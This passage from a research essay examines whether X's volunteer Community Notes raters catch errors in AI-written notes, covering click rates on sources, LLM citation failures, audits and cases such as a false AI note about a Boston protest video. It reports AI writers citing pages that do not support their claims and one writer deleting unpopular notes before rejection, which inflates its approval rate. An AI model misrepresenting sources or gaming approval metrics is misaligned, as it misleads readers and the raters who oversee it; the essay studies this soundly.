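Wu and colleagues tested the model's judgements by having three graduate students review 100 of its decisions on relevance and 100 on distortion. Their majority view agreed with all 100 relevance decisions and 99 of the distortion decisions. However, the students saw the model's decision and reasoning before judging whether both were acceptable. Si's participants sided with wrong explanations 65% of the time in a similar position, so the high agreement could partly reflect deference. Labels made without seeing the model's answers would have been a stronger test.

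The study gives some evidence that raters approve notes with faulty sourcing, but approved notes passed the source check more often than rejected ones (75% against 44%). These percentages can't be used to measure how well raters across the whole programme tell well-sourced notes from poorly sourced ones, because the sample is half approved and half rejected by design and leaves out every note without a verdict.

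In a separate blind comparison, three annotators chose between human-written notes and notes by Wu and colleagues' own system. They preferred the system's notes in 87 of 100 pairs when it ran on OpenAI's o3 model. The system's notes may have been better, since the annotators were supposed to weigh accuracy as well as neutrality and helpfulness, but this comparison can't separate quality from polish either. A direct test of the fluency claim would show raters the same claim and source in polished and clumsy wording, with and without a factual error.

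### When people distrust machines

Telling people that a machine wrote something often makes them trust it less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, even among people who already suspected AI use. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), health texts labeled as AI-written scored 3.82 out of 5 for trust, and those labeled as human-written scored 4.04. AI-written texts labeled as human-written scored highest, at 4.07.

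These results are relevant because X labels machine-written notes for raters. The same paper on book reviews cites evidence that the penalty arises when readers believe that only some of the content is AI-generated, and raters see such a mixture every day. But some of the gap may be a bonus for human authorship rather than a penalty for AI authorship. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people gave an average trust rating of 3.69 to commenters labelled human, 2.93 to those labelled AI and 2.83 to those with no label.

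A label that lowers trust doesn't necessarily help people find errors. According to the title of a 2024 paper by Altay and Gilardi, cited in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people doubt headlines labelled as AI-generated "even if true or human-made". If a label makes raters doubt accurate and inaccurate notes equally, it doesn't change how well they tell the two apart. Labels may not reduce persuasion much either. PsyPost reports an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling political messages as AI-generated did not stop people from believing them.

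In other studies people preferred the machine. Participants in one of Jones and colleagues' experiments followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes experiments in two countries where AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, mainly among progressives, while conservatives reacted about the same to both. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that trust in a fact-checker among 291 US adults depended on how strongly the interface brought to mind favourable beliefs about machines. An AI label could therefore make some raters suspicious and reassure others.

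Knowledge and habits of thought offer some protection. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort resisted persuasion best. True arguments were more persuasive than false ones only when people had been confident in their original answer. But confidence and personal knowledge can also mislead people. When Si's participants rejected a correct explanation, they most often relied on personal knowledge or a guess. One participant accepted a false claim about Alcatraz's music room because they remembered a tour of the prison.

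### From paid participants to volunteer raters

Some features of the experiments probably exaggerate how readily people defer to machine-written text. Si and colleagues used claims written to fool people, and students who tried Jones and colleagues' questions in advance got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Community Notes volunteers can choose notes on subjects they know, and they can open the source or search the web, which Jones and colleagues told participants not to do.

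X's volunteers, however, may pay less attention than paid participants. Study participants have to finish every item, and researchers exclude those who fail attention checks or answer too fast. Volunteers can rate a note in seconds without being removed for it. They also lose the benefit of choosing familiar subjects if they mostly rate whatever X shows them.

Volunteers may also object to a note's politics or to AI writing notes at all, which could make them look harder for mistakes. He and colleagues' results suggest that political differences alone give limited protection. They configured chatbots to lean left or right, and people's trust shifted even when the chatbot leaned away from them. However, their participants had no particular reason to argue, and people who volunteer to judge corrections on X may care much more. But a rater who marks down every machine-written note on principle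 doesn't help identify the inaccurate ones.

The largest difference is that X combines many raters' judgements. As a rough illustration, suppose ten raters behave like Si's participants, with three objections again enough to block a note. Each rater objects to an inaccurate note 35% of the time and to an accurate one 13% of the time. If they judge independently, they block about 74% of inaccurate notes and 13% of accurate ones. Ten fairly deferential raters could therefore still be a useful check, since together they would be about 3.3 times as likely to approve an accurate note as an inaccurate one, compared with 1.3 times for a single rater.

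But ten raters who read the same note are unlikely to err independently, because some false notes are more convincing than others. Suppose half the wrong notes are crude and each rater catches 65% of them, while the other half are plausible and each rater catches only 5%. The average is still 35%, but the group stops nearly all the crude notes and only about 1% of the plausible ones. Half of the wrong notes then get through, almost all of them plausible, compared with a quarter if raters erred independently.

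## Do raters open the cited sources?

Neither X nor any outside researcher appears to have published a figure for how often raters open the link in a note before rating it. The public rating records don't include clicks, so the figure can't be calculated from them. Researchers also don't seem to have surveyed contributors about how they rate, or tracked raters' clicks or eye movements. X could presumably count the clicks on its own rating form, but outsiders have to infer this from how other people treat links in short texts.

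### Why notes must cite a source

X began requiring sources on 17 October 2023. In its announcement, reproduced in Engadget's *X now requires community fact checks to include sources* (2023), X said that notes with sources were much more likely to earn Helpful status and that sources made notes "more easily verifiable by viewers and raters". According to Social Media Today, X admitted that some good notes need no source, such as one that points to a detail in the post's own picture, but considered these cases uncommon. X exempted only notes arguing that a post needs no added context.

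If raters like links without following them, one of X's two reasons can hold without the other. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 41,128 notes from October 2022 to June 2023, when sources were still optional and about 89% of notes had one. The odds that raters found a note helpful were 2.70 times higher if it had a link, equivalent to a 73% chance instead of 50%. Raters may have followed the links and found that they supported the notes. Writers who made the effort to cite a source may also have written better notes. Solovev and Pröllochs also suggest that raters who are unwilling to check a note's claims feel more confident when it offers more justification. Their data can't separate these explanations.

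### How often people click on references

Readers rarely open references. Piccardi (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged a month of clicks from English Wikipedia articles to their references and found about one for every 300 page views. Phone users clicked less than a quarter as often as people on computers (0.13% of page views against 0.56%), and many people use X on their phones. Readers clicked more often in shorter and lower-quality articles. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers, reports that the gap between low- and high-quality articles held at different levels of popularity. Piccardi's explanation is that people open a reference when the article lacks what they were looking for. If so, readers have little reason to open the sources of a note that completely answers a post's claim.

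The AI summaries at the top of Google's results are more like machine-written notes, because they are short and usually come with several links. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied 900 US adults who let the Pew Research Center record their browsing in March 2025. When a page had a summary, people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When a page had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

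The study was not an experiment, so it can't show that the summaries caused people to click less. The 1% figure is also approximate. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the researchers repeated the searches in April to find out what each summary cited, and recorded only its first three sources. They may have missed some clicks as a result, but they also counted any click on a link that appeared in both the summary and the search results as a click in the summary.

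People searching Google want an answer, while raters have a text to judge. Two small studies come closer to the rater's task. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without telling them to use the references. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%. Students hovered over references more often than they opened them, and they were mostly satisfied with the answers even when a system's references were poor. Mouse records can't show whether students checked the answers some other way.

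The other study, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), is the experiment with random citations described earlier. Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. They may have only hovered over a citation number to see the web address. People who checked reported less trust, perhaps because doubt led them to look. If X's raters behave the same way, the sceptical ones will do most of the checking, but a fluent note may not make them doubt it.

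On the earlier rough estimate, it takes about three objections to block a note. Suppose each of ten raters has a 10% chance of opening the link, and everyone who opens it notices an error on the page. The chance that at least one rater opens it is 65%, but the chance that at least three do is only 7%. Volunteers who care about corrections may well check more often than paid participants. If each has a 30% chance of opening the link, the chance that at least three do rises to about 62%. Whether rating can catch errors of this kind therefore depends heavily on how often raters open links, which has not been published.

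### Signs that raters avoid effort

*The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) examines how much effort X's raters make, but it counts their ratings rather than their clicks on sources. Wack, Warren and Alam collected 2,250 vaccine-related posts on which contributors had proposed notes between January 2024 and June 2025. They asked 382 US survey participants how hard it would be to fact-check the claim in each post.

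Contributors proposed as many notes on hard posts as on easy ones, but the most-supported note on the hardest posts received nearly 25 fewer ratings than the one on the easiest posts. X showed a note on 5.0% of the hardest posts and 9.3% of the easiest. Raters did not mark notes on hard posts unhelpful more often, so Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoided those notes rather than disagreed about them.

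If that is right, raters at least don't approve every note they don't bother to check. But it also suggests that volunteers seldom do the reading a difficult claim requires, and those who do rate such a note may already have felt sure of the answer.

The evidence for this interpretation is indirect. Only two participants judged each post, and they agreed very little about how hard it would be to check. Wack and colleagues argue that this noise makes their estimates conservative. Notes on posts that were harder to check cited fewer sources, so some may have deserved less support. The data end before the first AI writer arrived.

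### How a citation can fail

Some links do not open because the page has disappeared or a model invented the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 links from ten commercial AI systems. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open, depending on the system. Between 3% and 13% had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and so probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%. Operators can therefore prevent most of these failures, and X's admission check already tests for them.

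A page can also open, and be about the right subject, without supporting the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports and then compared each claim with the page it cited. These are the results for four of the models, all of which now have newer successors:

| Model | Link opened | Page was on topic | Page supported the claim |
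|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

By these figures, a rater who opened the link but only glanced at the page would usually find nothing wrong. The true failure rate may be lower, because a language model judged the claims and counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The method also applied each citation to any uncited sentences before it, which a writer may not have intended.

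Citations are probably less accurate in long research reports than in a 280-character note. When Onweller and colleagues limited two models to two tool calls, such as searches, the cited pages supported about 80% of claims. With 150 calls, they supported 58% for one model and 17% for the other. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and research agents, found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% for the agents.

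In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined where such errors arise in three open-source research agents. Components that summarised one document at a time made errors in 1% to 15% of the sentences tested, while a component that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62%. An AI writer that reads several search results and cites one of them may therefore be more likely to make these errors than one that summarises a single page, because its claim may have come from a page the note doesn't link to. Wu and colleagues' study of health notes suggests that human writers make such errors too.

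A link to a page about a different event can be harder to spot. A note on a flood video might mistakenly cite a genuine report of a flood in the same town two years earlier, with the same place names and similar pictures. None of these studies counts such errors separately, and checking only whether the page is on topic could easily miss them.

Finally, a citation may support the note but be useless to a rater who can't get past a paywall or read the language. A language model can use a police statement in Japanese that most English-speaking raters would have to translate before checking. Some sites also block automated checkers. In Rao and colleagues' second dataset, this happened with 6.6% to 17.0% of links, depending on the model. Most of the blocked links led to academic publishers, and nearly all the pages were live.

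People may not notice when references are faulty. Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 US adults, in which some participants saw AI search answers with references. The references were valid for some answers and broken or invented for others, but they raised trust equally in both cases. Ding and colleagues' participants, however, trusted random citations less than relevant ones, perhaps because a web address about an unrelated subject is easy to recognise as wrong.

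### One developer's check, and an error to test it on

An operator can compare a draft with its source before any rater sees it. In *World's First AI Community Note*, nathanpmyoung describes an early AI writer that did this. The bot sends a post to Perplexity, an AI search service, and a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) uses the results to draft a note. The bot rejects any draft without a link. For the rest, it fetches the text of the linked page and has the model check whether that text supports the note. Further filters remove notes that correct jokes or mostly agree with the post.

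The developer also forbids the model to claim that there is no evidence for something unless the linked source says exactly that. He reports that the bot tended to claim events hadn't happened based on only a small sample of search results. His post doesn't give the number of drafts that failed the source check. The same model writes and checks the note, so it might misread a page the same way both times.

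One of the sample notes in his instructions to the model shows how small a serious error can be. The post it corrects claims that the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh has 15.91% of the country's factories and produces 25.03% of its industrial value added. The sample note gives the figures from an official survey, which are 8.51% of factories and 7% of value added. Suppose an AI writer took the wrong number from the same page and submitted this instead:

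> Uttar Pradesh ranks fourth in India for factories, according to the 2023-24 Annual Survey of Industries. Its share of industrial value added is 8.51%, not 25.03%.

The note is neutral, answers the post directly, and has a working link to a government survey. A rater who knows something about India's economy would be right to think that 25.03% is far too high. A rater who opened the page and searched for "8.51" would find it, but would have to read the heading above it to learn that it is the state's share of factories.

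Even if a rater finds the mistake, the public might still see the note. The post it corrects is badly wrong, so a rater who noticed the slip could reasonably mark the note "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5. If three of ten raters did so and the other seven marked it helpful, the average would be 0.85, well above the roughly 0.7 that a note needs in the simplified example. Blocking the note would take about six such marks, compared with three marks of "not helpful".

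### Can raters judge a note without clicking?

Raters don't always need the source. A person who lives in the town shown in a video may recognise the street, and X concedes that some notes can be checked against the post alone. Wack and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which politically balanced groups of as few as twelve laypeople judged news headlines about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. A note needs close to twelve ratings for approval.

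Judging a headline, however, is more like judging the post than the note. In the Uttar Pradesh example, a well-informed crowd could reject the post's figure of 25.03% without knowing whether the right one was 7% or 8.51%. Prior knowledge often helps a rater see that a post is false, but it's much less useful for checking the specific facts in a note.

Raters can also rely on the source's reputation. Solovev and Pröllochs found that notes citing highly biased outlets, whether left or right, did worse than others, so raters seem to respond to which outlet a note cites. They had bias ratings for only about half of the links. They suggest that people follow the rule of thumb that experts are usually correct.

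This rule works fairly well when a human writer has read the source and reports it honestly. But a language model can attach a Reuters link to a claim that Reuters never made, and Onweller and colleagues' results suggest that models often pair a relevant page with a claim it doesn't support. The source's reputation doesn't help a rater tell whether the note reports the page correctly. The rating form has separate tags for good sources and for sources that don't support the note. A rater can choose the first after a glance at the web address, but usually has to read the page to choose the second.

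Raters also disagree about which sources deserve trust. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) compared notes with and without links to professional fact-checkers in a sample of 20,000 notes. Notes with these links had higher ratings on average. Raters praised their sources more often, but also complained more often that the sources were missing or unreliable. Elon Musk, X's owner, has told contributors not to cite "some bs press article", according to Social Media Today. Raters may approve or reject a note because it cites a fact-checker, without reading the source.

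## How accurate are the notes raters approve, and which do they turn down?

Low click rates on sources don't show how many errors reach the public, because raters can approve an accurate note without checking its source. Finding those errors requires checking the notes independently, which researchers have done for human-written notes, mostly on health. Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of approved AI-written notes, although AI writers produced more than half of all approved notes in June 2026.

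### The vaccine audit of 2024

The audit of vaccine notes that Miller and colleagues cite is a letter published in the medical journal JAMA in May 2024, sixteen months before the first AI writer arrived. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, researchers led by a team at the University of California San Diego took a random sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. Their reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of the notes accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate.

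With a sample of this size, the true share of faulty notes could be from about 1% to 6%. The reviewers also disagreed at first about the accuracy of 4% of the notes, slightly more than they eventually faulted, so the exact figure depends on how they settled those cases. Even so, the result is good, and the reviewers were well qualified to judge.

The result's implications for notes on other subjects are much less clear. About half of the sampled notes concerned side effects and another 37% concerned conspiracy theories. Health agencies and fact-checkers had written about both at length, so note writers had plenty to cite, and 93% of the notes used sources of high or moderate credibility. The letter also gives a single accuracy rate and doesn't compare the notes that raters approved with those they turned down.

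This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding of faulty sourcing in about a quarter of approved health notes. The JAMA reviewers asked whether a note was accurate, so a true note with a poor citation could pass.

### Do raters favour the better notes?

Wu and colleagues also report how many health notes raters had approved (2,971) and rejected (742) in all, which allows a rough estimate of how well raters distinguish well-sourced notes from badly sourced ones. If the sample's pass rates (75% for approved notes and 44% for rejected ones) hold for those totals, raters approved about 87% of the well-sourced notes that received a verdict and about 64% of the badly sourced ones, a ratio of about 1.4.

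This leaves out the 27,078 health notes that never received a verdict. The public didn't see those either, and nobody checked their sources. If a quarter of them were badly sourced, raters would have approved 9.8% of all well-sourced notes and 9.3% of all badly sourced ones, which is almost the same rate. If half were badly sourced, the figures would be 13.9% and 5.0%, so well-sourced notes would have been 2.8 times as likely to be approved. The approved notes alone therefore can't show whether raters barely help or help a good deal.

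*Fact-check?* (2026) estimates the ratio differently, using Grok's verdicts on whether 19,042 posts that users had asked to have checked were true. A note that calls a true post misleading is usually bad, so raters should approve fewer such notes. Among posts with a note flagging them as misleading, X displayed such a note on 27.5% of the posts Grok judged false and 15.5% of the posts it judged true, a ratio of 1.8. Raters were also more divided over notes on true posts, but they still marked them helpful 47.8% of the time, compared with 54.7% for notes on false posts.

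Writers did more than raters to separate false posts from true ones. Writers flagged 25.4% of the posts judged false and 10.0% of those judged true, a ratio of 2.5.

The estimate depends on Grok's verdicts. Random mistakes in those verdicts would make raters look less discriminating than they are, as would true posts that deserved a note because they left out important context. But Grok models also draft the Community Writer's notes, and raters would look more discriminating than they are if a note and a verdict shared the same mistake. Both estimates put raters' discrimination above 1 and well below the 5 that would remove four-fifths of errors. Neither estimate is precise, and Wu and colleagues' data contain no notes from X's AI writers.

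### What researchers have measured about machine-written notes

The R Street Institute compared 31,464 notes by 24 AI writers with 392,451 notes by humans, from September 2025 to 23 March 2026, and concluded that the AI notes were of higher quality. Its main measure, the Verdict Success Rate, is the share of notes approved out of all those either approved or rejected. AI writers scored 88.8% and human writers 68.5%. The study did not check whether any of the notes were true, so "quality" here means raters' approval. Miller and colleagues similarly define a "low quality" outcome as a note that raters rejected or its writer deleted.

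The rate also leaves out most notes, since only 6,391 of the machine-written ones, about a fifth, had received a verdict. A writer can improve its rate by choosing uncontroversial posts, or by deleting unpopular notes before raters reject them, as the Community Writer does. The study estimates that raters would approve another 6,193 machine-written notes if they got to them. That estimate assumes the undecided notes are as good as the decided ones, and it too predicts approval rather than accuracy.

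When raters in the study marked a machine-written note unhelpful, they most often said that the post didn't need a note (50.6% of these ratings). They called the note incorrect in 31.9%, and they could give more than one reason. The R Street Institute says that the rejected notes were often accurate but missed the point of the post. In one of its examples, the note correctly identified the origin of a meme character, but the post was a pop-culture joke. In another, the note correctly said that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there. If many rejected notes are like these, raters turning down 11% of the notes they decided on is poor evidence that they were catching errors.

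Wu and colleagues come closest to measuring the accuracy of machine drafts. They had 15 language models find their own sources and write notes on the same health posts that human writers had covered, and then applied the same source checks. These are the results for the human writers and three of the models, all from 2025 or earlier:

| Writer | Passed, on posts whose human note was approved | Passed, on posts whose human note was rejected |
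|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 75% | 44% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 94% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 53% | 52% |

The comparison with human writers favours the models, because each model wrote its note from the same passages that the judge, GPT-4.1, later used to check it, while a human writer may have relied on another part of the page. Comparisons between models don't have this problem, and the differences are large. OpenAI's o3 misrepresented relevant sources in about 2% of its notes, while Ministral 8B, a small model, did so in about a third. The other failures were notes whose sources contained nothing relevant to the post. X doesn't disclose which models operators use, and the R Street Institute could not find out.

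X's raters never saw these drafts, so we can't tell from them which errors raters would catch. Professional fact-checkers could judge the notes that raters did see, but so far researchers have asked them for their opinions of AI writers instead. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) reports interviews with 29 fact-checkers, who thought AI writers could support professional work but not replace it.

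The missing audit would be fairly simple, because X publishes its notes and their statuses. Fact-checkers would judge random samples of approved and unapproved machine-written notes without knowing which were which. They would check separately whether each claim was true and whether the cited page supported it. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error. About two of 205 approved notes would be faulty if raters approved accurate drafts at five times the rate of faulty ones (a discrimination of 5), and about ten if they approved both at the same rate. An audit no larger than the JAMA letter's could probably distinguish these cases, provided it also covered the unapproved notes to establish how many drafts were faulty to begin with.

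### Has an approved machine-written note proved false?

No journalist or researcher appears to have published an example of an inaccurate AI-written note that raters approved. The documented errors are in notes that raters did not approve. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found many machine-written notes that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context. One said that an incident in September 2025 had happened "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and another called Trump a private citizen. Raters voted against both. Anyone who follows the news could have spotted these mistakes without opening a link, so the votes show only that raters catch obvious errors.

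Approved machine-written notes may contain errors even though no example has been published. Raters had approved 5,673 of them by 23 March 2026. If those were as accurate as the vaccine notes in the JAMA letter, about 170 would contain a fault and about 28 would be plainly wrong. Approved notes can also lose their status as more ratings arrive, so a false one may have disappeared before anyone recorded it. The documented cases of approved notes with serious faults come from Wu and colleagues, who studied human-written notes and don't say what became of the faulty ones.

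### The Boston protest video

The best-known false note by an AI writer never appeared under a post. On 18 October 2025, MSNBC showed footage of a large crowd in Boston at one of that day's "No Kings" protests, and a proposed note on X wrongly said the video was from 2017. CJR identified the note's writer as Zesty Walnut Grackle, the alias of an AI writer that used X's official interface. Indicator ranked this AI writer as the programme's top contributor, with 174 approved notes out of 1,143, compared with 105 for the leading human.

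Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) describes how the claim spread. On 19 October an X user accused MSNBC of fraud in a post that included the video, with what looked like a screenshot of the proposed note in one corner, headed "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". The same day Senator Ted Cruz wrote that Democrats were "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017", in a post he later deleted. PolitiFact (2025), which rated Cruz's statement false, reports that Grok also repeated the claim in some replies to users. Four television stations in the Boston area and one in New Hampshire had shown similar footage during their live coverage.

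The note had links, but they didn't prove the footage was from 2017, according to a BBC finding cited by PolitiFact. A rater could have found this error by following the links and checking whether they showed the same event. Zesty Walnut Grackle eventually corrected itself, with a screenshot of its wrong note and a statement that the video was from 2025.

It is unclear whether raters stopped the note. The screenshot shows it still waiting for ratings, and the reports don't cover how raters eventually marked it. It may have stayed hidden because raters objected, or because too few looked at it. X's rule that a note stays hidden until enough raters approve it would have protected readers in either case. The two notes about Trump are better evidence of raters actively rejecting an error.

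The false note spread by screenshot before raters had finished with it. X has to show contributors unchecked drafts to get them rated, and any contributor can take a screenshot. Someone who sees the image elsewhere may recognise the Community Notes format without understanding that nobody has approved the text. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, told CJR that she couldn't remember an earlier case of this happening. More careful raters would not have prevented it, because the screenshot didn't depend on their decision. Since X lets a successful AI writer submit up to 500 notes a day, contributors will also see many more unchecked drafts than when only people wrote them.

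### The Los Angeles vote count

In June 2026 raters kept dozens of accurate notes from being shown to the public. Los Angeles held a mayoral primary on 2 June, and the Associated Press published the results through an automated feed. On the night of 3 June the feed added one batch of votes in two steps, a minute apart. The first added about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included the mayor, Karen Bass. The second added the votes for another group, which included Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger. Someone took a screenshot between the two steps, and posts claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes. In the full batch he received 21,870, more than Bass's 12,850.

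Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026), by Renée DiResta, reports 60 proposed notes on 29 posts in public data from 10 June. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Raters approved none of the notes. Fifty-one corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results page, and AI writers wrote 13 of those 51. Eight argued that the claim was true.

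The accurate notes got enough ratings, but raters disagreed about them. NoteTracker, a dashboard run by Toronto Metropolitan University, separates notes with too few ratings from those with disagreement, and it put nearly all the notes about Pratt in the disagreement group. DiResta concludes that people committed to the claim could in effect veto the correction. She doesn't report how raters at each end of the viewpoint scale marked the notes, and some may have objected to a note's wording or thought it unnecessary. But poor wording is unlikely to explain all 51 failures. The county's records were public, and the Trump administration's own prosecutor in Los Angeles, Bill Essayli, had checked them and called the claim false.

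X's collaborative-note tool made a subtler mistake. Under the original viral post, Grok drafted a note stating that the results showed "a batch where Spencer Pratt received no additional votes while others did", and cited NBC News and Wikipedia. The note accurately described what news sites had briefly displayed, but it supported a false conclusion. A rater who compared it with the screenshot would have found a match. Grok later corrected the note, and raters approved none of the erroneous versions.

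Raters approved none of the 51 accurate notes on this claim and none of the 8 inaccurate ones, because the same requirement for agreement held back both. Their ability to tell the two apart therefore can't be calculated here, and an audit of approved notes would miss the episode.

### What one operator's notes ran into

DiResta has since built her own AI writer to cover US elections, and describes it in a later essay for Agents of Influence. Several models choose posts, draft notes and check one another's work. She approves each note before it goes to raters, a step X doesn't require.

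Finding reliable sources was harder than she expected. State and local government sites often block bots, and election officials may answer a rumour on Facebook, where her bot can't always read the reply. The bot then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information. Someone less scrupulous could cite a loosely related page and submit the note at once.

Ratings were the other obstacle. When posts falsely claimed that James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, had been in a mental institution, contributors proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent ones. About 2% of those notes had been approved when she checked, and her bot's note had received five ratings. Raters also tended to reject notes that went beyond the specific claim. For example, she had hoped to respond to a local report of mail theft by adding national research on how rare voter fraud is.

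She later had the bot write about health as well, partly because X restricts writers whose notes seldom win approval. Notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, did well. Notes saying that studies show COVID-19 vaccines to be safe, or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer, got very negative ratings. This is one operator's experience, and she judged the accuracy of her notes herself. But it suggests a limit to the JAMA letter's findings, because the vaccine notes that reach the public could be almost entirely accurate while raters turn down many others that are just as accurate.

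### Why so few false posts carry a note

On 21 October 2026 NewsGuard published a review of 189 posts that repeated claims it had already debunked about the coming US midterm elections. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), 13 of the posts (6.9%) carried a note by 20 October. One post without a note had been up for more than seven months and presented a court-ordered extension of voting hours in Dallas County, Texas, as evidence of fraud. In an earlier NewsGuard study, 32% of 250 popular posts promoting false stories about the first week of the Israel-Hamas war in October 2023 carried a note. NewsGuard chose the two samples differently, so the lower share in 2026 may not reflect a real decline.

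NewsGuard's count is a fair measure of how often readers met these claims without a correction. It is weak evidence about raters' judgement because it doesn't separate the reasons a post might lack a note. Nobody may have proposed one, the proposed notes may have received too few ratings, or raters may have disagreed about them or rightly rejected a bad one.

*Fact-check?* found that of every 100 posts Grok judged false, about 25 had a note flagging them and seven displayed one. NewsGuard's figure for displayed notes was almost the same, although the posts were different. If the midterm posts followed a similar pattern, about 75 of the 93 in every 100 that displayed no note would have lacked one because nobody had written it.

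NewsGuard also looked only at false posts, so it would have missed bad notes that raters approved on true ones. Suppose raters see accurate notes on 25 of 100 false posts, approve seven of them, and reject every inaccurate note. Every note they approved would be accurate, but 93% of the false posts would have no approved note. If they approved all the notes without reading them, NewsGuard's measure would improve, because 25 of the 100 false posts would carry an accurate note.

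## What can the public rating data reveal about how carefully raters look?

Audits of finished notes can't show how raters reached their verdicts. X releases the individual ratings, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used 135 million of them, from 1.2 million people. Most of what researchers know about raters' behaviour comes from this data, but it records raters' decisions and very little about what they did beforehand.

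### What X publishes about a rating

The public record of a rating contains little more than the rater's code, the time, the mark and the tags. Birdwatch Archive's copy of a rating from 10 November 2025 gives the time to the thousandth of a second. Each rater's code stays the same across ratings, so a researcher can follow one person's ratings without knowing who they are.

The public data contains little else because, according to documentation from the programme's Birdwatch years, X takes it directly from the rating form and adds only minimal details, such as codes and the time. The record looks the same whether or not a rater opened the link, searched the web or asked a chatbot before filling in the form. The documentation also warns that X sometimes changes the questions on its forms, which makes it risky to compare tags over many years.

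The files also omit people who read a note without rating it, so nobody outside X can tell what share of readers had no opinion or gave up. Li and Bakker point out that when a post has several notes, the order in which a rater saw them is also unknown.

Asking raters for their own copies of the data wouldn't help much. X users can request an archive of their account, which lists the note, the mark, the time and any tags for each rating, according to a guide from Princeton University. The guide mentions no record of clicks or time spent.

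### How raters received one AI writer's notes

Li and Bakker's field test is the most detailed comparison of machine-written and human-written notes using these data. Their AI writer ran from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. For each post, one model (Grok 4 Fast) searched the web and X for evidence, and another (GPT-5 mini) decided whether a note was justified and wrote it. The writer skipped 29.0% of posts because they didn't seem misleading and 6.9% because it had too little evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and the analysis covers 108,169 ratings that 42,521 raters gave to the AI and human notes.

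The AI writer's approval rate was about five percentage points below the human rate, but its notes came later and collected fewer ratings. It could write about a post only after enough users had flagged the post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. The typical human note collected 51 ratings, and the typical AI note collected 22. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the gap disappeared, with approval rates of 27.9% for AI notes and 27.0% for human notes.

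For this reason Li and Bakker rely mainly on individual ratings. They fitted a model that predicts a rater's mark, from 0 to 1, while allowing for how lenient each rater is, how well each note does generally, and where the rater sits on the viewpoint scale. According to the model, machine authorship changes the predicted mark by

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

where f is the rater's position, negative on the left and positive on the right. For a rater in the centre, f is 0 and the machine's notes score about 0.10 higher, as if one rater in ten had switched from "not helpful" to "helpful". At −0.5 the advantage is still 0.10. At +0.5 it is only 0.01, and further to the right the formula predicts a disadvantage. The average rater on each side of the scale nevertheless preferred the machine's notes. Left-leaning raters marked 79.6% of them helpful, compared with 68.1% of human notes, and right-leaning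 raters 73.1%, compared with 67.5%.

The advantage shrinks in stricter comparisons. Li and Bakker recalculated helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the machine-written notes averaged 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes. They also paired each machine-written note with each human note on the same post and compared their scores on X. The machine-written note scored higher in 52.3% of pairs, but some posts have many more pairs than others. When every post counts equally, the share falls to 46.4%, which is statistically close to an even split.

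Many people rated both a machine-written and a human-written note on the same post, giving 21,978 paired ratings. Both notes got the same rating in 71.0% of pairs, the machine-written note got the better rating in 15.8%, and the human-written note did in 13.2%.

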